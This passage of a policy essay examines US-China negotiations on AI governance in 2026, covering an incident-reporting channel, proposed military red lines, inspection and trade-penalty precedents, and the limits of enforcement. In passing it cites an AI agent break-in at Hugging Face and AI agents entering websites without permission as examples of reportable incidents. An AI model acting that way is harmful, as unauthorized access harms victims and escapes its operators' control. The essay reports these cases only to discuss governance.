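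These policies can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of some models' weights, the files that make up a trained model. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping limits on advanced chips. Because the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, other governments would have reason to ask how long an American promise on AI would last.

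### Beijing's position

China speaks more warmly of international institutions than the United States does. On 28 September 2026 its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the UN should have the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, to promote joint research, help poorer countries use AI and coordinate rules and standards. His proposal included no inspectors or penalties. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Few of those countries have a frontier developer to regulate.

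Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, has suggested giving the organisation far more power than Li announced. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Huang proposes binding safety standards, monitoring and enforcement, starting with a framework convention and adding duties later. Separate treaties would cover military AI.

China is also tightening its national controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a model through a website or app. It also exempts technology that is already public. Both governments now treat parts of AI as strategic goods, which makes it harder for either to admit the other's inspectors.

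### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments as saying they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese one calls it "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also used "AI" throughout. The agreement therefore isn't limited to superintelligence as the draft treaties use the term.

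Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi stressed keeping it under human control.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangement has no verification or enforcement and would not slow either country down. She calls it a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces the risk of accidental conflict by making rivals less secretive.

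Even a warning system needs rules about what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. His example is an AI agent that gets into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold if it crossed the border, but probably not Chan's.

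EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would be useful, but it wouldn't let either government check the other's results.

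Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but this may overstate the outcome. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called only for more communication and coordination on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation but no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed.

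### The unofficial proposal

Shortly before the September summit, newspapers reported that American and Chinese experts wanted "nuclear-style safeguards" for AI. The reports were based on Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which recommends measures closer to Cold War hotlines and red lines than to the inspections that phrase suggests. In it, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University give an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

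The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protecting energy, finance and healthcare, setting up a military hotline for AI incidents, and agreeing on a definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, the two militaries could use the term for very different amounts of automation.

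Neither government has endorsed the proposal, but it builds on a November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Its bans apply to use, like the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and a violation could be harder to prove than a gas attack. If an AI system attacked a power grid, the victim would have to find out whether a person on the other side had ordered it.

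### Powers they have accepted elsewhere

| Power | For AI | For weapons or trade | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Two-way talks | The UN Security Council | Each has a veto |
| Incident reporting | A channel, with no published thresholds | The 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents | Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional |
| Inspection | None by a foreign government as of right | Chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites | Each chooses its nuclear sites, and US law limits chemical inspections |
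| Penalties | None from an international body | Trade retaliation approved by the World Trade Organization | The United States has since disabled the appeals court |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most encouraging precedent for inspections. Both countries joined in 1997, and both admit international inspectors to private chemical plants. But Congress weakened the arrangement the next year, when it passed the American law that carries out the Convention. That law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The United States also kept a national security exclusion when it accepted the nuclear agency's Additional Protocol. The Senate would probably add a similar exemption to an AI treaty, and it might cover the models that matter most.

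China has never let foreigners inspect its nuclear weapons, but it has accepted inspections of its conventional forces. Under a 1997 agreement, Russia and three Central Asian countries can check Chinese troops near their shared borders, and China can check theirs. The inspections cover a strip 100 km deep on each side and exclude the most sensitive secrets.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is the British government institute's testing of American frontier models, which no treaty requires.

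Both governments have accepted penalties in trade. China lost a World Trade Organization case over its limits on rare earth exports in 2014 and dropped its quotas in January 2015, though it introduced new licensing rules for some of these metals in 2025. In 2019 an arbitrator allowed China to retaliate against about $3.6 billion of American trade a year. Late that year the organisation's appeals court stopped working because the United States had blocked new judges. Countries that lose a case can still appeal, but the court can't hear them.

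The two governments have been less willing to accept international rulings on security than on trade. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling against its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. The trade precedent gives some hope that they would accept penalties over AI if they regard it mainly as an industry, but very little if they regard it mainly as a weapon.

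### Would a crisis change their minds?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes more politically damaging than cooperating. Their examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets and autonomous weapons that cross a red line. Chesterman holds a similar view of institutions generally, noting that the First World War led to the League of Nations, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He grants that governments sometimes act quickly, as they did on the ozone layer.

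Precedent supports hotlines. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963, eight months after they came close to nuclear war over Cuba. But Covid-19, one of the Chatham House paper's own cases, drove Washington and Beijing apart. Trump accused the World Health Organization of favouring China and announced in 2020 that the United States would leave. Biden reversed the decision, but Trump renewed it in 2025. That May, the organisation's other members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States.

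Much therefore depends on whether the two governments see a disaster as a common danger or as something one did to the other. An AI accident could easily look like an attack. The Hugging Face break-in was easier to interpret because the company, its agents and the victim's main offices were all American. The break-in may have helped bring about the incident channel, but it has not resulted in any inspectors.

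The Chatham House paper's practical advice is more convincing than its forecast. It recommends drafting agreements now, connecting technical experts and opening diplomatic back-channels, because crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones. These steps require few resources and would be useful even if the first crisis were small. Waiting for a large crisis is a poor plan for risks such as an engineered virus.

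### Pressure from trading partners

Supporters of market-access certification hope that other countries can make good rules a condition of trade. The EU tried something similar with both powers in 2012, when it began requiring foreign airlines to pay for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to take part without permission. Congress passed a law that let the US government forbid American airlines to comply. That November the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

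In 2016 the International Civil Aviation Organization agreed on a global scheme under which airlines offset some of the growth in their emissions. The scheme was much weaker than the European charge, but pressure from that charge probably sped up the negotiations. With AI, trading partners might likewise get a weak common standard by threatening to impose a strict one of their own, provided they could withstand the retaliation.

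They may also start from a weaker position than in 2012. According to Völkerrechtsblog, European privacy law changed practices around the world because companies had to follow it to sell in Europe, while the AI Act has so far had no comparable influence. The United States and China use trade to pressure each other over technology and market share, but neither has offered to relax its controls in exchange for safety inspections.

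### Demand from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-stage plan for restraining AI development, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

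The letter weakens the argument that Washington must protect its companies by refusing limits, since some of the people it would protect want limits. The letter did not persuade Trump. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that, weeks before Xi's visit, he had asked American companies not to slow down so that the country would keep its lead over China.

American chemical companies were more successful. They helped work out the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, then lobbied the Senate to approve it. Their reason was commercial, as the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out, and their main association warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the Convention in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

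The AI employees lack that leverage, since no existing AI treaty would cost American companies sales if their government stayed out. Industry demand and trade pressure would probably be stronger together than either is alone. If a group of large markets required safety certification for entry, American developers would have a reason to ask Washington to join. The carbon dispute shows that Washington might instead order them to resist.

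### Who holds the power?

Designs for an AI body tend to assume that governments can do what they promise. Chesterman questions this in a review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. He notes that Maas uses the word "we" more than 400 times without settling who "we" are. Governments can open and close markets, restrict chips and impose costs on companies. But a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safety measures and when to release it. Chesterman argues that institutional design cannot be separated from who holds these powers and what they want to do with them.

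He cites the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, as an example. In it, governments committed to bringing their own digital laws into line with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

An inspectorate would face the same difficulty. A treaty could oblige the United States to admit inspectors, but Anthropic or OpenAI would hold the logs, employ the people who understand them and know which models exist. The government might have promised to reveal information that it could get only from the company. Chesterman adds that much of the economy now depends on these companies' success, so a government would also hesitate to penalise one severely.

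The argument applies less well to China. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a huge financial technology company, two days before it was due. Even in the United States, companies have power partly because the government lets them keep it, and export controls on chips show that it can restrict their business. The companies' strongest advantage is knowledge, and a law requiring them to keep records and report incidents would reduce that advantage. Triolo thinks the US-China channel needs such a law anyway.

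### Talks without enforcement

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart to the nuclear agency is unlikely because verification is practically impossible. He points to secret research, huge numbers of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. He is right that policing everyone's use of AI is practically impossible, but he is too pessimistic about counting the chips in large data centres.

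In remarks reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He said the limited September results may therefore be nearly all that the relationship allows, but he still favours dialogue because it could help both governments understand the risks.

Supporters of the talks disagree about how much to ask of them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and arms-control negotiations. They would send senior officials together with real technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. A Tsinghua University researcher quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China also thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic. She suggests shared terminology and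 joint or parallel exercises to rehearse an AI emergency.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, goes further and wants the two governments to define in advance what kind of threat from frontier AI would make them slow development. This would be much harder to agree on than a list of telephone numbers, and there would still be no inspectors, but it could save months of argument in an emergency.

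The modest version seems more likely to survive the next dispute over chips, and it could prevent a war that neither government wants. It could do this without punishing anyone, since both sides would rather learn that an apparent attack was an accident. But both must be willing to talk during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.
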